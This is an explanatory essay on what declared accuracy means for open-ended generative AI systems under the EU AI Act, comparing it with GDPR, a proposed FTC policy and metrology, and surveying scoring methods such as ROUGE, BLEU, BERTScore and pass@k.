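# What declared accuracy can mean for open-ended generative systems

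## What must a provider declare about accuracy, and for which systems?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Much of it concerns high-risk systems, which fall into certain categories, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the award of public benefits, and must meet a set of requirements before they go on sale. One requirement is that the provider, which is whoever develops a system or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name, must make the system accurate enough for its purpose. In the instructions for use, the provider must also state the system's accuracy level and the metric used to measure it. These instructions go to the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority for non-personal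 purposes. The stated level and metric are the system's declared accuracy.

### Accuracy in a classifier

The duty is easiest to understand for a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a skin-cancer detector sorts photographs of moles into melanoma and not melanoma. To test it, a developer collects cases that doctors have already diagnosed, runs the program on them and counts the results. Suppose 10,000 people have a mole checked, 20 of them have melanoma, and the counts are as follows.

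| | Detector flags melanoma | Detector reports no melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has melanoma | 15 (correct) | 5 (missed) | 20 |
| Person has no melanoma | 85 (false alarms) | 9,895 (correct) | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In the narrow statistical sense, accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here (15 + 9,895) / 10,000, or 99.1%. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, here 15 of 100, or 15%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%.

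A program that answers "no melanoma" to everybody would be right about 9,980 people, so its accuracy would be 99.8%, higher than the working detector's. Its recall would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because it never predicts melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) open *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* with a real claim that a skin-cancer app detected melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". They point out that a program that always predicts no melanoma could score about as well, because melanoma is so rare in the general population.

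They argue more broadly that choosing a metric means judging which errors matter. The share of correct answers gives a missed cancer and a needless referral equal weight, which few patients would accept. Combined scores still require this judgement. The F1 score, for example, merges precision and recall into one number (twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.25 for the detector above), so a reader cannot tell which kind of error lowered it.

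The mix of test cases also matters. If half the people in the test had melanoma, and the detector's error rates for people with and without melanoma stayed the same, its recall would stay at 75%, but its accuracy would fall to about 87% and its precision would rise from 15% to about 99%. A percentage therefore means little until the reader knows the metric and the test population. Once those are fixed, anyone who counts the same four cells will get the same figure.

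### Systems that write

Generative systems have no such cells to count. A language model, the kind of generative model behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a marker that ends the output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 200 possible texts of 200 tokens, a number with about 940 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to list, and many may serve the reader equally well. Such output is open-ended, meaning that a request has no single right result. The same is true of generated images, although image generators often work differently, starting from random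 noise and refining it in steps.

A benefits office might use an assistant that reads an applicant's file of forms, payslips, letters and medical reports, then writes a summary and a recommended decision for the caseworker, who decides the case. The recommendation resembles a classifier's answer because it is either "grant" or "refuse", and someone can check it against the outcome the benefit rules required.

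The summary, by contrast, can be scored in more than one defensible way. Suppose it makes fifteen statements, of which fourteen agree with the file and one gives the wrong date for the applicant's last day of work. It also leaves out a dependent child. A provider that marks whole summaries would count this one as a failure, 0 out of 1. A provider that marks individual statements would score it 14 out of 15, or 93%, and the missing child would not lower the score because only statements in the summary are marked.

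### What the instructions must contain

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (paragraph 1). Their instructions must state the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics (paragraph 3). The article sets no minimum figure and names no metric, and the Act uses "accuracy" to mean more than the share of correct answers. Paragraph 2 only requires the European Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods and benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a set scoring method). In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues considered it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

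*Article 13*, which governs the instructions for use, is more specific. The provider must name the metrics and state the level of accuracy against which it tested and validated the system. That level must also be the one that "can be expected". This covers both a past result and a forecast, which can differ. For example, a provider may have tested the benefits assistant on 500 typed files from one city, while half of its customers' files are handwritten. Article 13 partly addresses this gap by requiring the provider to describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the test data.

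The same article requires the information to be complete, correct and clear, so a false figure would breach it. It is less clear whether a true but misleading figure would, such as the 99.8% accuracy of the program that never finds a melanoma. *Recital 74* states that providers should communicate the expected level of the performance metrics in an easily understandable way, free of misleading statements. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. A court could still use this one to read "complete" and "clear" strictly.

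Besides the instructions, the provider keeps a technical file for authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. *Annex IV* lists the file's contents, which include the instructions and more detail on several points that affect accuracy.

| Matter | Instructions for use, for the deployer | Technical file, for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Level tested, validated and to be expected | Overall expected level in relation to the intended purpose |
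| Metrics | Which ones | Which ones, and why they suit this system |
| Groups of people | Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Degrees of accuracy for specific groups |
| Testing | Relevant information on test data, when appropriate | Procedures, main characteristics of the data, test logs, dated and signed reports |
| Limits | Circumstances that may affect accuracy | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk |
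| After sale | Changes in performance that the provider planned in advance | The system for evaluating performance in use |

The row on metrics matters most for open-ended output. The provider must explain to the authorities why its metrics are appropriate, but Article 13 does not expressly require it to give the deployer that explanation. A benefits office could therefore be told that summaries score 93% "at statement level", but not why the provider counted statements or that it did not count omissions. The provider may include its reasoning, and one could argue that the instructions are not complete without it, but the text does not settle the point.

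### What the deployer does with the figure

*Article 26* requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor its operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules).

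The declared figure is an obvious baseline for that monitoring. A clinic whose melanoma detector has a declared recall of 75% can follow up its patients, count the cancers the detector missed, and notice if recall is nearer 50%. A benefits office can make the same kind of comparison for recommended decisions, but it can do so for the summaries only if it knows what the provider counted as an error, who or what judged the summaries, and which files were used. Article 13 requires the provider to declare the metric, but the Act doesn't specify how exact the description of the metric has to be.

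The deployer is also partly responsible for accuracy. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, so an office that feeds in illegible scans may itself cause a shortfall in accuracy. The deployer must tell applicants that they are subject to the system, but Article 26 does not oblige it to give them the accuracy figure.

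### Which systems, and from when

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent conformity assessment, as many medical devices do. Or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas from biometrics to the administration of justice. Point 5(a) of that annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

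No provider has to declare accuracy yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

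According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), systems on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The draft sets that date at 2 August 2026, the original start of the Annex III duties. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A benefits assistant already in use would fall under the 2030 deadline.

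The Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The draft is still the best available guide to how authorities are likely to decide which systems are covered.

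It is fairly clear when the benefits assistant would be high-risk. *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples from the European Commission, classes a system as high-risk if it analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. A chatbot that answers the case handler's legal questions about a particular application is also high-risk. A tool that only summarises medical reports falls within Annex III, but the Commission would exempt it under Article 6(3), which lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. In exempting the summariser, the Commission assumes that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

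Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take the full assistant out of the class. Under the European Commission's draft, human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, and it matters to the exemption only where it helps to show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Splitting the product into a summary module and a recommendation module would not take it out of the class either, because the Commission assesses such combinations as one system when their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that act in linked steps.

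Oddly, the provider must declare accuracy if the system adds a recommendation to its summary of a file, but not if it produces the same summary alone. An omitted diagnosis can mislead the caseworker in either case. The exemption depends on the caseworker reading the original reports, but the office bought the tool to condense them.

### General chatbots and the models underneath

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A general chatbot is therefore not high-risk merely because someone could use it to assess a benefits claim. Accuracy is measured against the same purpose, so if the provider leaves the purpose vague, it is unclear what the declared figure measures.

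In its draft, the European Commission considers it insufficient for a general chatbot's provider to rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation, examples or marketing promote those uses. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the intended purpose to include them, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This part of its reading is more contestable, because the Act has a separate concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside the intended purpose, and a provider could argue that silence about a use does not amount to intending it. If the Commission's view holds, a provider that says nothing about high-risk uses could owe accuracy figures for benefits decisions, exam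 marking and job applications all at once.

If a provider excludes high-risk uses, responsibility can move to whoever ignores the exclusion. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A benefits agency that sets up a general chatbot to recommend decisions would meet the last condition. It would then have to test the chatbot and write the declaration that its own monitoring relies on. It is less certain whether an agency changes the intended purpose simply by letting caseworkers paste files into an unmodified chatbot. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

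The original provider must normally help. Since the 2026 amendment, this includes providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. So the sentence that keeps the chatbot company out of the high-risk rules can also leave the agency to measure accuracy without the company's help. Another paragraph of the article, which has no such opt-out, softens this somewhat. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools or components to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs.

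Companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build systems, have had separate duties since August 2025. *Article 53* requires them to document their testing process and evaluation results, and to provide these on request to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. *Annex XII* sets the minimum for this information: the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, input and output formats, and information about the data. It does not require an accuracy figure. Models under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt from both sets of documentation unless they pose systemic risk.

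A builder could argue that it needs the model's test results to comply with Article 15, and that the general wording of Article 53 entitles it to them. But even with those results, a model's score on general questions would be weak evidence of whether it summarises a disability claim correctly. The builder of the benefits assistant would still have to test the whole system, including its prompts, document reader and caseworker screen, on files like those it will handle.

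## What does "accuracy" mean in law and in measurement science?

The AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy but does not define the word. Data protection law, US consumer protection law and metrology (the science of measurement) each use it differently, so the same output can be accurate in one sense and inaccurate in another.

### The AI Act: whether the system can do its job

The closest thing to an official definition of accuracy is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). In it, the Commission asked CEN and Cenelec, two European standards organisations, to write technical standards for high-risk systems. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.

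For these standards, accuracy means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which it calls narrower and only one of several possible metrics. The share of correct answers, 99.1% for the melanoma detector described earlier, is therefore only one way to measure accuracy.

The definition first appeared in a footnote to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022). It reappeared in the request the Commission sent in May 2023. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, had complained in early 2022 that the bill relied on the wrong kind of metric. In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, Shrishak (2023) thought the definition was a step in the right direction but the term itself was still misleading.

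The Commission has also tightened its requirements for the declaration. In its 2022 draft, it asked for standards "allowing providers to declare" metrics and levels. Under the 2025 request, the standards must require providers to select and declare them, measure them reliably and validate that they work, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, the standards must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system.

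This definition covers omissions, such as the dependent child missing from the benefits assistant's summary, so a provider that counts only false statements measures only part of the system's accuracy. But capability is a property of the whole system, so one bad summary does not disprove it, just as one missed melanoma does not show that a detector is useless.

Accuracy is hard to judge here because a capability is not a number and the provider has a large say in defining the task. If the provider's instructions describe the summary as a first overview for a caseworker who will read the whole file anyway, omissions count for less than if the provider sold it as a substitute for reading the file. A dispute about accuracy can therefore easily become a dispute about how the provider described the task.

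The definition also has limited legal weight. The Commission addressed the request to the two standards organisations, not to providers or courts, and wrote the definition for the standards, so a court could read Article 15 differently. Still, the broad reading fits the article's reference to accuracy "metrics" in the plural, since one metric would be enough if accuracy simply meant the share of correct answers.

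A provider would breach the Act if its system's accuracy were too low for the intended purpose, or if the instructions left out or misstated the level or the metric. Either way, the evidence would be results over many cases.

### Data protection: whether information about a person is true

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller, who decides why and how to use the data, must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The data must be true of each person, so a controller that holds correct data on 999 people can still be in breach over the thousandth.

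The purpose of the data affects what counts as inaccurate. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that mistakes in an exam candidate's written answers did not make the data inaccurate, because an exam script exists to record what the candidate knew at the time, and the mistakes are part of that record.

The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. Guidance on AI from its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses "accuracy" for the data protection principle and "statistical accuracy" for the engineering sense, which is how often a system gives the right answer on correctly labelled test data. A system does not need to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the principle, but an organisation that stores a system's guess about someone should record it as a guess so that nobody mistakes it for a fact.

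The ICO extended this reasoning to generative models in a 2024 consultation. In its view, a tool that helps game designers invent storylines need not produce accurate output, but one that summarises customers' complaints must be accurate in both senses. The summary must reflect the documents, and its information about the customer must be correct. The benefits assistant is much closer to the complaints tool.

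The principle is harder to apply to a general chatbot that invents facts about people. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, has brought two such complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person only by suppressing other information as well. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as the convicted murderer of two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

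The Austrian authority passed the birth-date complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025. By then, no authority had ruled on either complaint.

It is unclear what OpenAI would have to correct, because a language model has no date-of-birth field that someone can edit. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model does not store personal data, although it accepted that people have rights over what a chatbot outputs about them. On that view, filtering the output might be enough, but noyb wants the model itself corrected. A task force of EU data protection authorities reported in May 2024 that warning users about unreliable output is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

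### US consumer protection: whether a company hid what its system aims for

In the United States, the word "accuracy" has become part of a dispute about political bias and state regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners had voted 2–0 to publish.

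The proposal rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. As the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, summarises the FTC's usual test, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The law firm summary in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* shows how the FTC gets from that test to AI outputs:

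1. AI companies market their systems as problem-solving tools. In doing so they represent, openly or by implication, that the systems give the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers trust the systems. One developer found that they accepted outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.
3. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
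4. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards some other goal, without disclosing it, is probably deceiving them, whatever its motive. The FTC's example is a model trained to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions.
5. Pressure from a state law is no excuse. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI Act, which it says pushes companies to avoid outputs that could have a discriminatory effect, and it considers such laws preempted (overridden by federal law) where they conflict with Section 5.

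The FTC does not treat a false answer as a violation in itself. It distinguishes steering from hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce because of technical limits. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that, in the FTC's view, hallucinations generally do not raise the same concerns as steering. The FTC judges a design decision against what the company led consumers to expect.

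A company may also pursue other goals if it discloses them prominently. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further a system departs from ordinary expectations, the more visible and persistent the disclosure must be.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in full in the Federal Register on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July. At the end of August, the register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even if the FTC adopts it, the statement would only explain how the agency reads existing law.

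### Objections to the FTC's proposal

Critics with different politics argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank, argue that the FTC may police commercial speech, such as advertising, but that a chatbot's answers are mostly not commercial. They recall that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself. They argue that the FTC likewise "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity".

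Szóka and colleagues allow that the FTC may act against claims that someone can objectively disprove, at least where health is at stake. In 1967, for example, the FTC acted against Rodale Press for advertising that readers of its health encyclopedia could prevent most diseases. Szóka and colleagues do not discuss declared accuracy figures, but a figure such as "93% of statements correct on these 500 files" is much closer to a checkable claim than to a slogan about fairness.

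In their joint *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also argue that the FTC favours one political viewpoint. They point to its examples of distortion, which are the correction of "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'". They also object to the disclosure option, under which a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They see this as a forced profession of belief.

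They object less to factual disclosures, such as a model's training sources or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Benchmark results might be added one day, but the groups consider today's benchmarks too unreliable to require their disclosure and would rather use them to check companies' voluntary claims. An American version of the AI Act's duty to declare accuracy could therefore face constitutional objections.

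Critics also doubt that the FTC has the authority. Its earlier AI cases concerned false claims about what a product could do, and the three groups argue that Section 5 does not cover the content an expressive product generates. They add that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data to show what consumers expect. ICLE points out that the major providers promise nothing like perfect accuracy. OpenAI, for instance, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%".

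This last argument seems somewhat weak, because the FTC objects to deliberate steering, and a warning about mistakes does not tell users that a company has deliberately put another goal ahead of accuracy. The lack of evidence about what consumers expect is a more serious problem, since the theory depends on those expectations.

Even sympathetic critics disagree with the FTC about preemption. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws, but opposes federal policing of algorithms' output and wants Congress to write a national framework. ICLE knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with the FTC Act. The FTC's proposal supports ICLE on this point. If a prominent disclosure cures the deception, as the FTC suggests, a company could satisfy both laws by following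 Colorado's and telling its users so.

Vagueness is the objection most relevant to declared accuracy. The FTC asks whether a company intentionally made its system produce a "worse" output, which presupposes a better one. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, lists summarising documents among the tasks that often have no single verifiable answer. To demonstrate this, the firm asked three leading chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin D. Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but one added Albert Einstein and the other two added Henry Ford, and neither choice is wrong.

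ZwillGen also questions the line between steering and hallucination. Developers decide how readily a model should guess instead of declining to answer. A model that guesses more will usually give more answers and more false ones, so its hallucination rate results partly from a deliberate choice, though the FTC treats hallucinations as a technical limitation.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation go further and call accuracy "incoherent" when applied to a language model as a whole. Individual facts in an output can be right or wrong, but they think calling the model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate. This argument is persuasive for a general chatbot that people use for recipes, poems, and much else, but less so for the benefits assistant, which does one task and whose answers can be checked against a file.

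### Metrology: closeness to a true value

Metrologists start from a quantity, such as the mass of an object. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the field's standard dictionary, defines measurement accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true value of that quantity. ISO 5725, an international standard on measurement methods, divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results comes to an accepted reference value. Precision is how close the results are to one another. (This is not the classifier's precision, the share of alarms that are correct.)

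Suppose two scales each weigh a 10 kg reference weight five times.

| | Readings (kg) | Average | Standard deviation (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 10.21, 10.19, 10.20, 10.22, 10.18 | 10.20 | 0.016 |
| Scale B | 9.7, 10.3, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.00 | 0.224 |

Scale A is precise but not true, because it consistently reads 0.2 kg too high. Scale B is true on average but imprecise. If these figures hold in the long run, the typical error of a single reading combines the two components:

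average squared error = (average − true value)² + (standard deviation)²

The square root of this is about 0.20 kg for scale A and 0.22 kg for scale B, so the scales are almost equally inaccurate. But the owner of scale A can subtract 0.2 kg from every reading, while the owner of scale B has to average several readings or buy a better scale.

Generative systems can show both kinds of error, because their output usually varies from run to run. Suppose an applicant's last day of work was 14 March. If the benefits assistant gives 4 March in all 20 runs on the same file, the error is consistent, and the provider can find it with one test. If it gives the right date in 14 runs and various wrong dates in the other six, a single test will probably miss the problem.

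A date has a true value, but it is much less clear what the true value of a whole summary could be. Under ISO 5725, a reference value can come from scientific theory, from experimental work by a national or international organisation, from consensus in a scientific or engineering group, or, failing these, from the average of a specified set of measurements. No theory yields the correct summary of a benefits file. A panel of experienced caseworkers could agree on a model summary, but another panel might write a different one that was just as useful. Averaging many caseworkers' ratings would give a number, but the "true value" would then be their collective opinion.

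A more basic obstacle is that a summary is a text, not a quantity. The provider must first choose a quantity to measure, such as the share of correct statements, and each quantity has its own reference.

The chosen quantity also has to be defined exactly. Metrologists use the term *definitional uncertainty* for the doubt that remains when the definition of a quantity lacks detail. More careful measurement cannot remove it. Two providers could both measure the summary correctly and still report different scores. One counts fifteen statements, one of them false, and reports 93%. The other splits the longer sentences, counts twenty statements, still with one false, and reports 95%.

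In the *International Vocabulary*, accuracy has no numerical value. One measurement can be more accurate than another, but the number attached to it expresses its error or uncertainty. A metrologist would therefore not call either percentage an accuracy. The AI Act uses the word more loosely in "level of accuracy", and a metrologist would want to know how far the 93% might be from the true share.

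### One wrong date under each meaning

Suppose a summary gives the applicant's last day of work as 4 March, but the employer's letter in the file correctly gives 14 March. The table shows how each meaning of accuracy applies to the summary's sentence. The American case assumes that the provider also sells the assistant in the United States.

| Meaning | What is judged | Against what | What would be a breach | The wrong date |
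|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The system | Its intended purpose and declared level | Accuracy too low for the purpose, or a missing or false declaration | Not a breach by itself |
| GDPR | Data about one person | The truth, given the purpose of the data | Failing to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate and correct errors | A breach if the office fails to take those steps |
| FTC proposal | A design decision | What consumers reasonably expect | Undisclosed, deliberate steering | Not a breach if it is an ordinary hallucination |
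| Metrology | A measured value | A true or reference value | None, unless a contract or rule sets a tolerance | An error of ten days |

The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the benefits office here, because the office controls the applicant's data, while the AI Act's accuracy duty falls on the provider. If the applicant points out the mistake and the office refuses to correct it, the office breaches the GDPR even if the assistant performs exactly as declared.

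A provider's declaration can also be false even though the office meets its duty under the GDPR. Suppose the provider declares that 99% of statements are correct, but one wrong date appears in every three summaries of fifteen statements each. Then only 44 out of 45 statements are correct, or about 98%, and the declaration is false. If caseworkers catch and correct every wrong date before using it, the office may still have met its duty.

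The two laws also lead to different results when the file itself is wrong. If the employer's letter mistakenly gave the date as 4 March and the assistant copied it, the provider could reasonably score the sentence as correct, because the task was to summarise the file. The office would still hold a false date about the applicant, who could demand a correction.

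## How can an output be scored when many answers are acceptable?

To declare an accuracy level, a provider has to score its system's outputs numerically. Nobody can list every acceptable summary of a benefits file, and a system that reproduced one caseworker's summary word for word would be no better than one that reported the same facts in different words.

Outputs can also be partly right. "She earned €1,450 a month until 14 March" may give the right date but the wrong amount. A marker who can only choose between correct and incorrect can't record that. Awarding half a point would record it, but treats the date and the amount as equally important.

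Omissions are harder still to score, because the marker has no sentence to mark. To notice that a summary leaves out a dependent child, the marker needs a separate list of what the summary should contain. Someone also has to decide how much each item matters. Leaving out the child could cost the family money, while leaving out the applicant's old job title probably wouldn't.

Finally, text has no natural unit to count, which is why the same summary could score either 0% or 93% in the earlier example. Some benchmarks split the text into separate factual claims and check each one. The methods below mostly avoid that step by replacing "is this output correct?" with an easier question.

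### Overlap with a reference answer

The simplest substitute is to have a person write a reference answer in advance and then measure how closely the output's wording matches it. Word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognition, does this directly. A program finds the smallest number of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that would turn the reference into the output, and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

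word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Lower is better. The measure suits transcription because a recording has more or less one correct transcript.

Translations and summaries can be worded in many ways, so developers usually score them with looser measures that count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) an output shares with a reference text. BLEU, designed for translation, is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It combines the precision for runs of one to four words and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Without that penalty, a system could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. ROUGE, a family of measures mainly for summaries, puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and developers often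 report it as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

Suppose the reference is "The applicant is eligible because income is below the limit", which is true and has ten words. The table shows how a false sentence and a true sentence score against this reference.

| | "The applicant is not eligible because income is below the limit" | "She qualifies, since she earns less than the threshold" |
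|---|---|---|
| True? | No | Yes |
| Words in the output | 11 | 9 |
| Words shared with the reference | 10 | 1 ("the") |
| Precision | 10/11 | 1/9 |
| Recall | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0 |
| Word error rate | 10% | 90% |

The false sentence does far better on all three measures. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes both problems and a third. The simplest versions of these measures ignore word order, so a scrambled sentence can score as well as an intelligible one.

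*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) attributes this to n-gram measures weighing all parts of a text equally, although a few words may carry most of the meaning. The problem gets worse as texts get longer. Adding a "not" to a 200-word summary identical to its reference would lower ROUGE-1 from 1 to 0.998.

Overlap measures are still useful to developers. They take very little compute, and a sudden drop in score between two versions of the same system is a sign that something has gone wrong. But a benefits office that read "ROUGE-1: 0.48" in its instructions for use would learn almost nothing about how often the summaries are false.

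### Learned measures of similarity

BERTScore gives credit for similar meanings as well as identical words. It uses a language model to convert each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, again as precision, recall and F1. "Qualifies" can therefore earn credit for matching "eligible". COMET, designed for translation, is a model trained on human quality ratings. It uses the source sentence, the translation and a reference to predict the rating a person would give.

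These measures usually agree with people better than word counts do. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), COMET and a similar learned measure, MetricX, agreed best with human judgements, while BLEU was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto. *VakyArth* (2026), a benchmark for Indic languages, found a rank correlation of 0.86 between COMET and human scores, where 1 means they ranked the translations identically. But that figure relies on only one human rater per language, and agreement was highest where the errors were large and obvious.

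Automatic measures agree with human ratings much less on difficult text. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested eight models on *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel full of cultural allusions. For individual passages, every automatic measure correlated very weakly with human ratings, and passages with similar automatic scores often got noticeably different ratings from people.

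A measure can also rank whole systems well but judge single outputs poorly, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out in an average. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that, in a 2025 competition between translation measures, large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but older measures that use a reference translation did better on single segments of text. A measure that works only on averages is therefore little help to a caseworker reading one summary.

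Providers can also inflate these scores, even without meaning to. Some translation systems generate several candidates and keep the one that an automatic quality measure rates highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), a report on the same conference's translation contest, warns that rankings based on automatic measures may favour such systems. Human evaluation decides the contest's official ranking. A declared figure would have the same bias if the provider had used the declared metric, or a closely related one, to select the system's outputs.

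### Running the output

Two programs can do the same job with different code, so comparing a program's text with a reference makes little sense. A tester can instead run the program through unit tests, which are short checks that feed it known inputs and compare its results with the expected ones.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied this to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They wrote 164 programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted an attempt as correct only if it passed every test. The BLEU scores they calculated for working and broken programs overlapped heavily.

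Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, they reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts works. They generated n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated:

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. If a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three succeed, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

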